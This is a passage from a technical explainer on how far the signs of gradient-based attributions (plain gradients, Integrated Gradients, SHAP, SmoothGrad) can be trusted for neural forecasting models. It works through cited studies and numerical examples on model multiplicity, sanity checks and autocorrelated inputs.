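Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can assign identical labels everywhere and still have unrelated gradients, except near the boundary between labels. A forecast is a number rather than a label, so two forecasters that agree everywhere also have the same gradients. However, two forecasters can be equally accurate and still make different forecasts. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) proves that forecasts with the same absolute error at every step can move in opposite directions at every step, if the real series changes little. For example, if the true value stays at 50, the forecasts 51, 49, 51 and 49, 51, 49 are both wrong by 1 each time.

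Two equally accurate models can also disagree about the sign of the response to an input. Suppose the true outcome is 50 + 0.1x, and two models predict 50 + 0.4x and 50 − 0.2x. Both have an absolute error of 0.3|x|, but their gradients have opposite signs. This happens only because the error in the slope, 0.3, is larger than the true slope, 0.1. Equally accurate models can therefore disagree most easily about features with weak effects, or about directions in which the training data hardly vary.

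Real forecasters can have nearly equal errors and still make different predictions. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next day's volatility, the size of price swings, for S&P 500 stocks. They combined four network designs with three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights in training, and tested them on 564,795 observations. In one experiment, pairs of networks had the same starting weights and data order, and differed only in their optimiser. Their predictions differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent of it.

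Cortesi and colleagues also set one past day's volatility to a range of values, with all other days at their average, and recorded the output. Networks of the same design trained with different optimisers produced differently shaped response curves, and some dampened large shocks more than others. The networks also relied on different parts of the 100-day history, but this comparison uses absolute attributions, which do not show whether the networks disagreed about direction.

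Such differences can reflect real differences between the models. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied decision-making programs that had different gradient-style explanations, even though formal verification confirmed that they behaved identically in their original environment. The programs behaved differently when the environment changed, so the explanations had reflected a difference that was not visible in the original behaviour.

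Disagreement between equally good models weakens a claim about the world based on their explanations. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. In one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in importance for one model and eleventh for another with almost the same accuracy. An analyst who had trained only the first model could have reported its ranking as a fact about the data. Developers can also deliberately train models to give misleading explanations.

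Averaging several models makes the sign more repeatable. The derivative of an average forecast is the average of the models' derivatives, so differences between seeds partly cancel. Suppose a derivative varies across seeds in a bell curve with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. Two single models then give opposite signs 43 per cent of the time, while two averages of 15 models do so 5 per cent of the time. Black and colleagues found that averaging roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on their main measures. The resulting sign is faithful to the averaged forecast but may be wrong for any single model in the average.

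### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same model at the same input, as they did for Higgs and colleagues' Lorenz-63 network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. It argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods explain the same output and share choices such as the baseline. Opposite signs, like those for temperature in the electricity model, therefore don't necessarily mean that either method is wrong.

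Disagreement between runs of the same method is harder to justify. SHAP, a popular attribution method, measures how much each feature adds to a prediction, averaged over many combinations of the other features. It fills in the missing features from a sample of background data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and input, drawing new background samples each time. For one confident credit refusal, the three most important features in one run were all different from those in another.

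The model hadn't changed, so its irregularity can't explain the difference. Replacing the background data with a few cluster centres can reduce the variation, but Hwang and colleagues found that the results could then be far from those computed with the full data. The plain gradient involves no sampling, so repeated runs of a fixed model without random components give the same sign, apart from rounding errors when a derivative is almost zero.

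### Scrambling the weights

An explanation can also be too stable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the explanations at each stage. If an explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. They also compared explanations from networks trained on correct labels with explanations from networks trained on shuffled labels.

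The plain gradient and GradCAM, which highlights the regions that matter to a late layer of the network, passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

Signs from Guided Backpropagation are especially unreliable because the method sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. For example, a network that computes 3ReLU(x) − 5ReLU(x) has a derivative of −2 at x = 1, but Guided Backpropagation drops the −5 and returns +3.

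After the network's weights were randomised, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps still looked similar to the originals and their absolute values remained correlated, but the correlation between signed values fell to about zero. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier paper by the same group, explains why. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero whatever the weights. The other pixels' scores depend partly on their brightness, which randomisation doesn't change. Much of the visible pattern therefore came from the image, but the signs depended on the network.

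Löffler and colleagues repeated the weight test on time-series classifiers and got similar results. The plain gradient scored well, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM often gave similar explanations for trained and randomised networks.

Later work questioned what the test measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because of the added noise rather than because it had reflected what the network learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the result. Its revised test trains networks to identify different objects in images that contain more than one, so a good map should highlight a different object for each network. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation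 passed, so this test gives no reason to prefer the gradient over Guided Backpropagation.

Neither version of the test can show that a sign is correct. If a programming error reversed every sign in a gradient map, the map would pass the weight test exactly as well as the correct one, because reversing both the original and the randomised map leaves their correlation unchanged. Gradients from forecasting code that detaches the window's mean would probably pass too, because they depend on the trained weights even where their signs are wrong.

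## Do integrated gradients and other averages give a more reliable sign?

When a gradient changes sharply between neighbouring inputs, an obvious remedy is to average it over many inputs. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and SmoothGrad all do this, but they average over different inputs. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP also multiply the gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, which can reverse the sign. A positive sign therefore means something different in each method.

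### What the averages measure

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined Integrated Gradients for input i, with actual input x and baseline b, as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The integral is the average derivative along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). Software approximates it by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points on that line.

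Integrated gradients solves saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the one from the example of the shop that runs out of stock. At x = 2, the gradient is zero. On the path from a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. That equals the full rise in the forecast from 0 to 1. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

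If a model has only one input, completeness means that Integrated Gradients is simply f(x) − f(b). A plus means that the forecast is higher at today's value than at the baseline. Take the electricity model 50 + 0.02(T − 18)² at 16 degrees, where the gradient is −0.08:

| Baseline temperature | Integrated Gradients | Average gradient on the path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.20 | −0.20 |
| 18 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
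| 25 | −0.90 | +0.10 |

With a baseline of 18 degrees, the multiplier (input minus baseline) is negative, so it reverses the sign of the average gradient. Dividing by the multiplier leaves the average gradient itself, but this doesn't always restore agreement. With a baseline of 25 degrees, for example, the average gradient is positive because most of the path lies above 18 degrees, where warming raises demand.

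GradientSHAP avoids relying on a single baseline. It is based on expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) presents as an extension of Integrated Gradients. The formula averages over baselines z drawn from the data:

GradientSHAPᵢ = average over z of [(xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (z + α(x − z)) dα]

The attributions now add up to the difference between this forecast and the average forecast over the baselines. If the three temperatures in the table are equally common, the score is −0.67, so the forecast at 16 degrees is 0.67 gigawatts below the average. The score correctly compares this forecast with those for typical days, but it doesn't show how the forecast would change if the day were warmer.

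The function f = x₁ − x₂ from Hui and colleagues isolates the effect of the multiplier, because its derivatives are constant and averaging them changes nothing. At the point (1, −1), the gradient is (1, −1), but Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives (1, 1), and so does GradientSHAP if the baselines average zero. The input x₂ gets a plus because f is 2 with x₂ at −1 but would be 1 with x₂ at 0, even though this means that raising x₂ lowers f.

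SmoothGrad has no baseline and no multiplier. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With enough copies, a plus sign means that a small increase in the input raises the average forecast over noisy versions of the window. The sign still gives the effect of a small change, but in a smoothed version of the model.

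Smoothing works well on the function 0.7x + 0.01 sin(1000x), whose slope keeps changing sign although the forecast rises overall. With σ = 0.01 and many samples, the swings in slope cancel and SmoothGrad approaches 0.7. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change in their maps beyond 50 samples, but here an average of 50 has a standard error of about 1, so its sign is wrong about 24 per cent of the time. Comparing the forecasts at x and x + 1 gives the right direction with only two model runs.

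Smoothing also doesn't help when the forecast changes direction over a wide range of inputs. In the electricity model, the derivative is a straight line, so the effects of positive and negative noise cancel. At 16 degrees, SmoothGrad therefore gives −0.08 on average at any noise level, even though warming by 5 degrees raises the forecast.

Smilkov and colleagues developed SmoothGrad for image classifiers and judged the results by eye. They recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range because it produced sharp maps that kept the structure of the image. They inspected 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. These comparisons are evidence that the maps look plausible, but not that their signs are faithful.

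### Equal attributions, opposite slopes

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot, in general, show how a model responds to changes near the current input. The proof relies on two properties that both methods have, completeness and linearity. The baseline for completeness may be a single input or a whole distribution. Linearity applies to models that are a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and requires each feature to receive the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model.

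Together, these properties imply that each input's attribution in such a model equals the value of that input's function at the actual input, minus the function's average value over the baselines. This formula doesn't depend on the slope at the actual input, so a model's designer can choose the slope and the attribution independently.

Suppose the actual input x is 1, the baseline is 0, and a user wants to know what happens when x changes by up to 0.2. Model A's forecast is x. Model B's forecast is 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both forecasts are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so the integrated-gradients attribution is 1 for both. But raising x to 1.2 increases A's forecast to 1.2 and lowers B's to 0.8.

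Bilodeau and colleagues' proof generalises this construction. It takes any behaviour near the input, extends the function outside that range as a straight line, and sets the line's slope so that the values at the baselines produce the required attribution. Models that behave identically near the input can therefore have very different attributions. Model C forecasts 3 − 2.75x up to x = 0.8 and x after that. It responds exactly as A does to changes of up to 0.2, but its attribution is 1 − 3 = −2.

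Suppose the user sees an attribution of 1 and has to say whether the forecast rises or falls with x. A user who answers "rises" with probability q is right for model A with probability q and for model B with probability 1 − q. These two probabilities add up to 1 whatever q is, as they would if the user tossed a coin without looking at the attribution. By the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this total for every model in the class.

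The theorem applies only when some of the baselines lie outside the range the user cares about and the class of models includes functions that bend as B does. ReLU networks meet the second condition, since model B is 1.5x − 2.5ReLU(x − 0.8). Linear models don't, and for them the attribution divided by the distance from a single baseline equals the slope.

This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't mean that attribution signs are wrong half the time in networks trained on real data, and a user who knows more about the model might do better than guessing. However, it does mean that an attribution near zero isn't enough to conclude that a feature has no effect, which is a common inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values (the scores SHAP computes) close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival outcome.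 In the electricity model, a baseline of 20 degrees gives 16 degrees an attribution of exactly zero because the two forecasts are equal, but cooling from 16 to 6 degrees raises the forecast by 2.8 gigawatts.

Better axioms wouldn't remove the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients partly by showing that only the straight path treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four other sets of axioms. But the impossibility theorem applies to every complete and linear method, so it covers Integrated Gradients whether or not the method is unique.

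The plain gradient isn't complete. For x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1), its entries add up to 0, but the forecast differs from the baseline's by 2. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the gradient, which does distinguish the models above, giving +1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient perfectly separates models that respond to an input from models that barely respond. Complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing, however small the changes. For example, if the user cares only about changes of up to 0.002, a version of model B can turn at 0.998 instead of 0.8 and still have an attribution of 1.

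In the proof, how small the range must be depends on the model, although the proposition is worded as if one range would work for a whole class of models. For any range set in advance, some model rises at x = 1 and turns down almost immediately, so the gradient would be misleading for most of the range. The proposition therefore guarantees no more than the definition of a derivative does.

### How often the signs disagree

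Cases like model B might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the signs disagree on average in a very simple family of models. In one version, f = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is x = 1, and the baselines have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75 (for example, +0.87 and −0.87 equally often).

The forecast at x = 1 is a − 1, and the average forecast over the baselines is 0.75a. The attribution is the difference, 0.25a − 1, while the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. For a = 1, the attribution is −0.75 and the slope is +1. The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the attribution only when a is above 4, so the signs disagree for a between 0.5 and 4, or about 31 per cent of draws. The disagreement comes from the curve between the baselines and the input, not from the multiplier, which is positive because the input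 is above both baselines.

Bilodeau and colleagues state that for any power of x from 2 upwards, the disagreement rate is between 25 and 50 per cent if the baseline average of that power is between 0.5 and 1. Their proof also assumes that the baselines average zero, which the proposition doesn't mention. Without that assumption, the rate can be much lower. If the baselines cluster near the input, with a mean of 0.9 and a mean square of 0.82, the attribution becomes 0.18a − 0.1. The signs then disagree only for a between 0.5 and 0.56, or about 2 per cent of draws. With baselines that close, the attribution is nearly the same as comparing the forecasts at two neighbouring inputs.

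They then ran experiments with trained networks on five tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and took 20 test examples. To find the true direction of a feature's effect, they made 20 copies of each example with that feature shifted by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. They took the direction to be positive if the average output was higher for the increases than for the decreases.

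The researchers then predicted this answer by checking whether each attribution exceeded a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds. In a separate task, they used the size of the attribution to predict whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs at noisy copies of the input.

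SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but not others. On images, where the features were single pixels, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on simple tables may be close to linear, which would make local slopes more informative.

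Integrated Gradients generally did worse with each feature's average as the baseline than with its minimum. One likely reason is that no feature can be below its minimum, so with that baseline the multiplier never reverses the sign. The experiments didn't include the average gradient without the multiplier, so we can't tell how much of the poor result came from the multiplier and how much from averaging along a long path. They also didn't include forecasting models, but they did test direction explicitly, which makes them more relevant to gradient signs than tests that only rank features by importance.

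Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely before querying the model. To show how many queries a task can take, they consider a model whose output never changes by more than its input, and test whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent can change the output by at least 1 per cent. For one feature, their formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ of finding a real effect with n random queries, which is 92 per cent after five. For ten features that may act together, a success rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. But someone who wants to know the effect of one specific change in one input needs only two forecasts.

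### The sign depends on the scale

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* studies a version of Integrated Gradients that averages gradients over only part of the path from the actual input towards the baseline and leaves out the multiplier. It proves that the sign of this average can change with the fraction of the path covered.

In the electricity model, for example, the input is 16 degrees and the baseline is 25. Averaging the gradient over the first fraction s of the path from input to baseline gives 0.18s − 0.08. The average is −0.035 for the first quarter of the path, +0.01 for the first half and +0.10 for the whole path. It is zero when the averaging stops at 20 degrees, where the forecast is the same as at 16.

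Each of these signs is correct for its own stretch. Warming to 18.25 degrees lowers the forecast, while warming to 20.5 or 25 raises it. In a model with one input, the sign of the average gradient always matches the effect of moving to the end of the stretch. An analyst could average the gradient over the temperature change of interest, but running the model at both ends would give the same answer with less work. With several inputs, the match can fail because Integrated Gradients changes all the inputs together along the path.

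The general proof treats the model as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a single wave, the average slope over an interval is the change in the wave's height from start to end, divided by the interval's length. As the interval gets longer, its far end passes over peaks and troughs, so the average slope can change sign repeatedly.

The same analysis explains why the plain gradient is often noisy. Differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency, so small, rapid fluctuations can dominate the gradient even if they barely affect the forecast. Averaging suppresses the fastest waves first. For the function 0.7x + 0.01 sin(1000x), at a point where the slope is −9.3, SmoothGrad's expected value is −5.4 with a noise level of σ = 0.001 and +0.59 with σ = 0.003. The sign changes at about σ = 0.0023. A SmoothGrad sign is therefore incomplete without its noise level, and a level chosen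 to make the map look good may not match the size of change the reader has in mind.

### Squared gradients and signed weights

*On Spectral Properties* recommends squaring the gradients before averaging them, so that positive and negative values can't cancel. It tested this with a vision transformer on 10,000 photographs by restoring pixels in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the network's confidence recovered. Squaring raised this measure from 0.227 to 0.401 for Integrated Gradients without the multiplier, and from 0.230 to 0.375 for SmoothGrad.

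These results support using squared gradients to find important pixels, a task where losing the gradient's sign does little harm. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, though both are evidence of a ball. Losing the sign matters more in forecasts, and *On Spectral Properties* also lists time series among the kinds of data that its independent noise doesn't suit.

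Myana and colleagues tested the effect of restoring the signs more directly. Their variant of Integrated Gradients uses weights based on squared gradients, so every input gets a positive attribution for a step where the output rises. For example, suppose f = x₁ − 0.5x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, which raises the output by 0.5. At the recommended setting, the variant assigns about +0.28 to x₁ and +0.22 to x₂, even though raising x₂ lowers the output. Standard Integrated Gradients assigns +1 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂.

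In their ablation (an experiment that changes one component of a method to measure its effect), Myana and colleagues multiplied each weight by the sign of the gradient at that step. In the example above, this changes x₂'s score to −0.22, which has the right sign, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

On six image networks, the signed version's maps overlapped more with the labelled objects, scoring 0.18 to 0.25 compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for the original, but the share of correctly classified pixels fell on all six. Fidelity scores also got worse. On one vision transformer, the score for restoring pixels in order of importance fell from 0.69 to 0.41. The signed maps were also less stable, because a tiny change in a gradient near zero can flip its sign.

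Myana and colleagues attribute the mixed result to cancellation. The gradient of a background pixel in a photograph often changes sign along the path, so its signed contributions cancel, whereas the gradient of a pixel on the object tends to keep the same sign. The signed score therefore gives more weight to pixels that push the output in a consistent direction, and can miss a pixel that matters at the actual input but had the opposite effect earlier on the path. They conclude that the sign at each step isn't the main factor in an explanation's quality.

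That conclusion holds for ranking pixels, which is what the fidelity tests measured. They didn't measure whether increasing a pixel with a positive sign increased the output, so the drop in fidelity doesn't show that the signed version gets directions wrong more often.

### When an attribution is the right tool

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to divide a prediction among its inputs, not to predict the effect of a further change. They justify using a baseline by arguing that people assign credit or blame to a cause by imagining its absence. Dividing up a prediction is a legitimate goal, and the gradient is often a poor way to do it. For example, it gives customer demand zero credit for sales in a shop that has sold out.

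According to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026), banks regularly rerun their forecasts of credit losses with new loan data and economic scenarios, and risk managers have to explain why the total has changed. Many replace one input at a time with its new value and record how much the forecast moves at each step. The steps always add up to the total change, but the amount assigned to each input depends on the order of replacement.

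The order can reverse the sign of a contribution. In the river model, 30 + (0.5s − 0.2)T, suppose the March forecast uses a temperature of 5 degrees with full snow cover, and the July forecast uses 10 degrees with none. The forecast flow falls from 31.5 to 28.0. If the analyst updates the temperature first, the temperature contributes +1.5 and the loss of snow contributes −5.0. If the analyst updates the snow first, the loss of snow contributes −2.5 and the temperature contributes −1.0.

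Integrated Gradients removes this dependence on order by changing both inputs together, starting from the March inputs. Along the path, the derivative with respect to temperature falls steadily from +0.3 to −0.2. Its average is 0.05, so temperature's share is 5 × 0.05 = +0.25. The derivative with respect to snow averages 3.75, so the loss of snow contributes −3.75. The shares add up to the actual change of −3.5. The March baseline is also less arbitrary than an input of all zeros, because the manager wants a comparison with the March forecast.

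Averaging over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value, produces the same shares in this example. It takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, since k inputs have 2ᵏ combinations of old and new values, or more than a million for 20 inputs. The amount of computation for Integrated Gradients depends mainly on the number of points on the path. Mei and Lin suggest checking the gap between the sum of the computed shares and the true change, and using more points if it is too large.

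Mei and Lin warn that the straight path must pass through meaningful inputs, which may be impossible if the two runs contain different loans or the bank has replaced the model. A different path could also produce different shares.

Two complete attribution methods can still divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which could represent a sales forecast limited by either stock or demand. With a stock of 1, a demand of 3 and a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to stock, while the Shapley value gives half to each. They call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* provides a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, to address this kind of ambiguity.

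An attribution still can't replace a gradient or an input intervention. In the river example, the temperature's share of the change in the forecast since March is +0.25, but the derivative on July's bare ground is −0.2. Warming therefore contributed positively to the change under this rule, but one more degree in July would lower the forecast.

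## What does the sign mean when successive values move together?

A partial derivative holds every other input fixed, but neighbouring values in a time series usually move together. If a lake is unusually high on Monday, it is probably high on Tuesday too. Because of this tendency, called autocorrelation, a past value can have a negative gradient even though forecasts are usually higher when that value is higher.

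### Three effects of one past value

Suppose yₜ is a lake's level today, in centimetres above its long-run average, and yₜ₋₁ is yesterday's level. Tomorrow's level is 1.5yₜ − 0.6yₜ₋₁ plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster that has learned this rule exactly predicts 1.5yₜ − 0.6yₜ₋₁.

The gradient for yesterday's level is −0.6, so raising yesterday's figure in the data file by 1 and leaving today's unchanged lowers the forecast by 0.6. The negative sign is easier to understand if we write the forecast as 0.9yₜ + 0.6(yₜ − yₜ₋₁), which combines today's level with the latest rise. For a given level today, a higher level yesterday means the lake has risen less, so the model forecasts a lower level tomorrow.

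Suppose an analyst compares past windows in which yesterday's level was higher or lower. The rule implies that the correlation r between successive days satisfies r = 1.5 − 0.6r, so r = 0.9375. When yesterday's level is 1 higher, today's is therefore 0.94 higher on average, and the forecast is 1.5 × 0.9375 − 0.6 = 0.81 higher, which is the associated effect.

A storm that added a centimetre of water yesterday would have a larger effect. According to the rule, it would raise today's level by 1.5 cm and the forecast by 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.6 = 1.65 cm. This is the propagated effect, which combines the direct effect of yesterday's level on the forecast with its effect through today's level. It is larger than the associated effect because a high level yesterday usually follows a high level the day before, which pulls today's level down, while the storm raises yesterday's level without changing the day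 before.

| Effect | Change in yesterday's level | Change in today's level | Change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (the gradient) | +1 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Associated | +1 | +0.94 | +0.81 |
| Propagated | +1 | +1.50 | +1.65 |

All three numbers are correct, but they have different uses. An engineer who suspects that yesterday's gauge reading was too low needs the direct effect, because correcting it won't change today's reading. Someone who knows only that the lake was high yesterday and wants to guess the forecast needs the associated effect. Someone working out how yesterday's storm changed the forecast needs the propagated effect. The gradient's minus sign does not mean that high water yesterday goes with a low forecast.

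In this example, yesterday's level can realistically vary while today's stays fixed. Among windows with the same level today, yesterday's level has a standard deviation of 1.25, so differences of 1 are common. An analyst who compared only those windows would find the −0.6 in the records.

Economists call the propagated effect an impulse response. *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models* (2025) defines it as the difference between a series' future path with and without a shock. In a nonlinear model, this difference can depend on the size of the shock, the preceding values and later noise. *Forecasting, Causality, and Impulse Response with Neural Vector Autoregressions* (2019) computes it for a neural network by feeding the shock through the model recursively and subtracting the forecast without the shock.

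This requires a model that predicts the steps in between. A network that forecasts only the level 30 days ahead can't show how yesterday's storm changed today's level. Similarly, Kechyn's sales network predicts sales but not promotions, so it can't show whether a jump in sales would lead the shop to cancel a later discount.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, split the total effect of a feature into a direct and an indirect part. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, so the season affects the prediction only indirectly, by changing the temperature. For the storm, the direct part is −0.6 and the indirect part, through today's level, is +2.25.

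The indirect part depends on what causes what, which can't be determined from correlations alone. Heskes and colleagues show that four causal structures can produce the same data but require different explanations. In a time series, the order of events rules out some of these structures, since today's level can't cause yesterday's, but a hidden cause could still affect both.

### Two models that agree on all real data

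The gradient is harder to defend when one input completely determines another, because then the change it describes never occurs in a real window. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) bases its main objection to gradients on this case.

The paper represents a model as a dependency graph. An arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the two are still statistically dependent once all the other inputs are known. A faithful explanation, in the paper's sense, has to imply the same dependencies as this graph. The paper derives two conditions from this:

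- **On-manifold evaluation:** an explanation may depend only on how the model behaves on inputs that the data can produce. Two models that agree on all such inputs must get the same scores.
- **Conditional separation:** an input must score zero if it is independent of the forecast given the other inputs.

The paper then tests explanation methods on windows of two values, an earlier one x₁ and a later one x₂. In the first scenario, x₂ = δx₁ plus noise. One model, f₁ = βx₂, uses only the later value, while another, f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁, uses both. In the second scenario there is no noise, so x₂ is always δx₁. This scenario adds a third model, f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The bracketed term is zero for every real window, so f₃ always gives the same forecast as f₁. The paper concludes that x₁ should score zero in f₃ as well as in f₁.

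These are the scores for x₁:

| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score, according to the paper | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP is a common way of estimating SHAP scores. FIT and WinIT use a second model to replace an input with a value that is likely given the other inputs, and Dynamask replaces it with a blurred version of the series. These three methods avoid unrealistic inputs, but FIT and WinIT miss the real influence of x₁ in f₂, and Dynamask barely detects it.

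The gradient correctly separates f₁ from f₂, because the derivative of βx₂ with respect to x₁ is zero however strongly x₁ and x₂ are correlated. The paper's abstract criticises gradients for confusing direct effects with effects that pass through a later value, but this objection depends on f₃.

The scores fit γ = δ = 0.5, which makes the derivative of f₃ with respect to x₁ equal to −γδ = −0.25, though the table gives only its absolute value. With β = 1, the models are f₁ = x₂ and f₃ = 1.5x₂ − 0.25x₁. Both forecast 2 for the real window (4, 2) and 2.5 for the real window (5, 2.5). But for (5, 2), which never occurs, f₁ forecasts 2 and f₃ forecasts 1.75. The gradient of −0.25 correctly describes f₃ as a function, even though it makes no difference to any real forecast.

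Real data can't determine that sign. The model x₂ + c(x₂ − 0.5x₁) gives the same forecasts on real windows for every value of c, but its derivative with respect to x₁ is −0.5c, which can be any number. With c = −0.8, the model is 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂, so the sign for x₁ is positive. A linear model trained by gradient descent from weights of zero would learn this version, because each update adds a multiple of the input to the weights and x₁ is always twice x₂. Different starting weights can lead to a different c, so two training runs could produce identical forecasts on real windows but opposite signs, an extreme case of the disagreement between equally accurate models.

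So there is a good reason not to show −0.25 to someone who will use the model only on real windows. But the paper's own criterion doesn't work well here either. If x₁ always determines x₂, then x₂ is also independent of the forecast once x₁ is known. Read literally, the definition removes both arrows and leaves the forecast depending on nothing, although the paper's diagram keeps the arrow from x₂.

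A model that computes 0.5x₁ agrees with f₁ on every real window, so the first condition requires the same scores for both models. If x₁ scores zero in f₁, it must also score zero in the 0.5x₁ model, even though x₁ is the only input that model uses.

The paper also proposes a test for real data. If an explanation gives an input a score of zero, marking it as irrelevant, then changing that input with the rest of the window fixed should not change the forecast. In f₃, raising x₁ by 1 with x₂ fixed lowers the forecast by 0.25, which agrees with the gradient, so a score of zero for x₁ fails the test.

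The derivative for a joint change that stays within the data does satisfy the first condition. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ by 0.5, f₁ rises by 0.5, and f₃ changes by −0.25 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The result is the same for every c. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* recommends directional derivatives of this kind. However, the 0.5 is the response to the joint change, and the data give no basis for dividing it between x₁ and x₂.

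Exact dependence also occurs in practice, for example when a team gives a model both the daily values and their seven-day average. Suppose the forecast is 0.9 times the average minus 0.1 times the latest value. The derivative for the latest value is −0.1 with the average held fixed. But raising the latest value by 1 also raises the average by 1/7, so the forecast rises by 0.9/7 − 0.1, or about 0.03. The analyst can get the right sign by including the calculation of the average in the differentiated program.

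Neighbouring values usually depend on each other strongly but not exactly, and it's unclear how much of a trained forecaster's gradient reflects input changes that never occur. The evidence is better for images. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a classifier's gradient points in directions in which real images vary. On all six datasets, the share was larger than for a random vector but smaller than for Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad or Input×Gradient. They also showed that a classifier can be accurate on new images without its gradient pointing mostly in those directions.

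*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) explains this theoretically, also for images. A model's gradient lies along the data exactly when its output is robust to changes that move an input off the data. Among the toy models above, only 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂ meets this condition. Its forecast stays the same when x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 2, which is a move at right angles to the line of real windows.

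### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have had much the same argument about how SHAP should fill in missing features. The interventional (or marginal) version draws their values from the data regardless of the known features, while the conditional (or observational) version draws only values consistent with the known features.

In the lake example, suppose yesterday's and today's levels are both 1, so the forecast is 0.9 above its average. The interventional scores are the gradients times the levels, which gives −0.6 for yesterday and +1.5 for today. The conditional scores are +0.38 and +0.52, so yesterday's score changes sign. Learning yesterday's level first raises the expected forecast by 0.81, while learning it after today's level lowers the expected forecast from 0.94 to 0.90. Yesterday's conditional score is the average of these two changes, +0.81 and −0.04.

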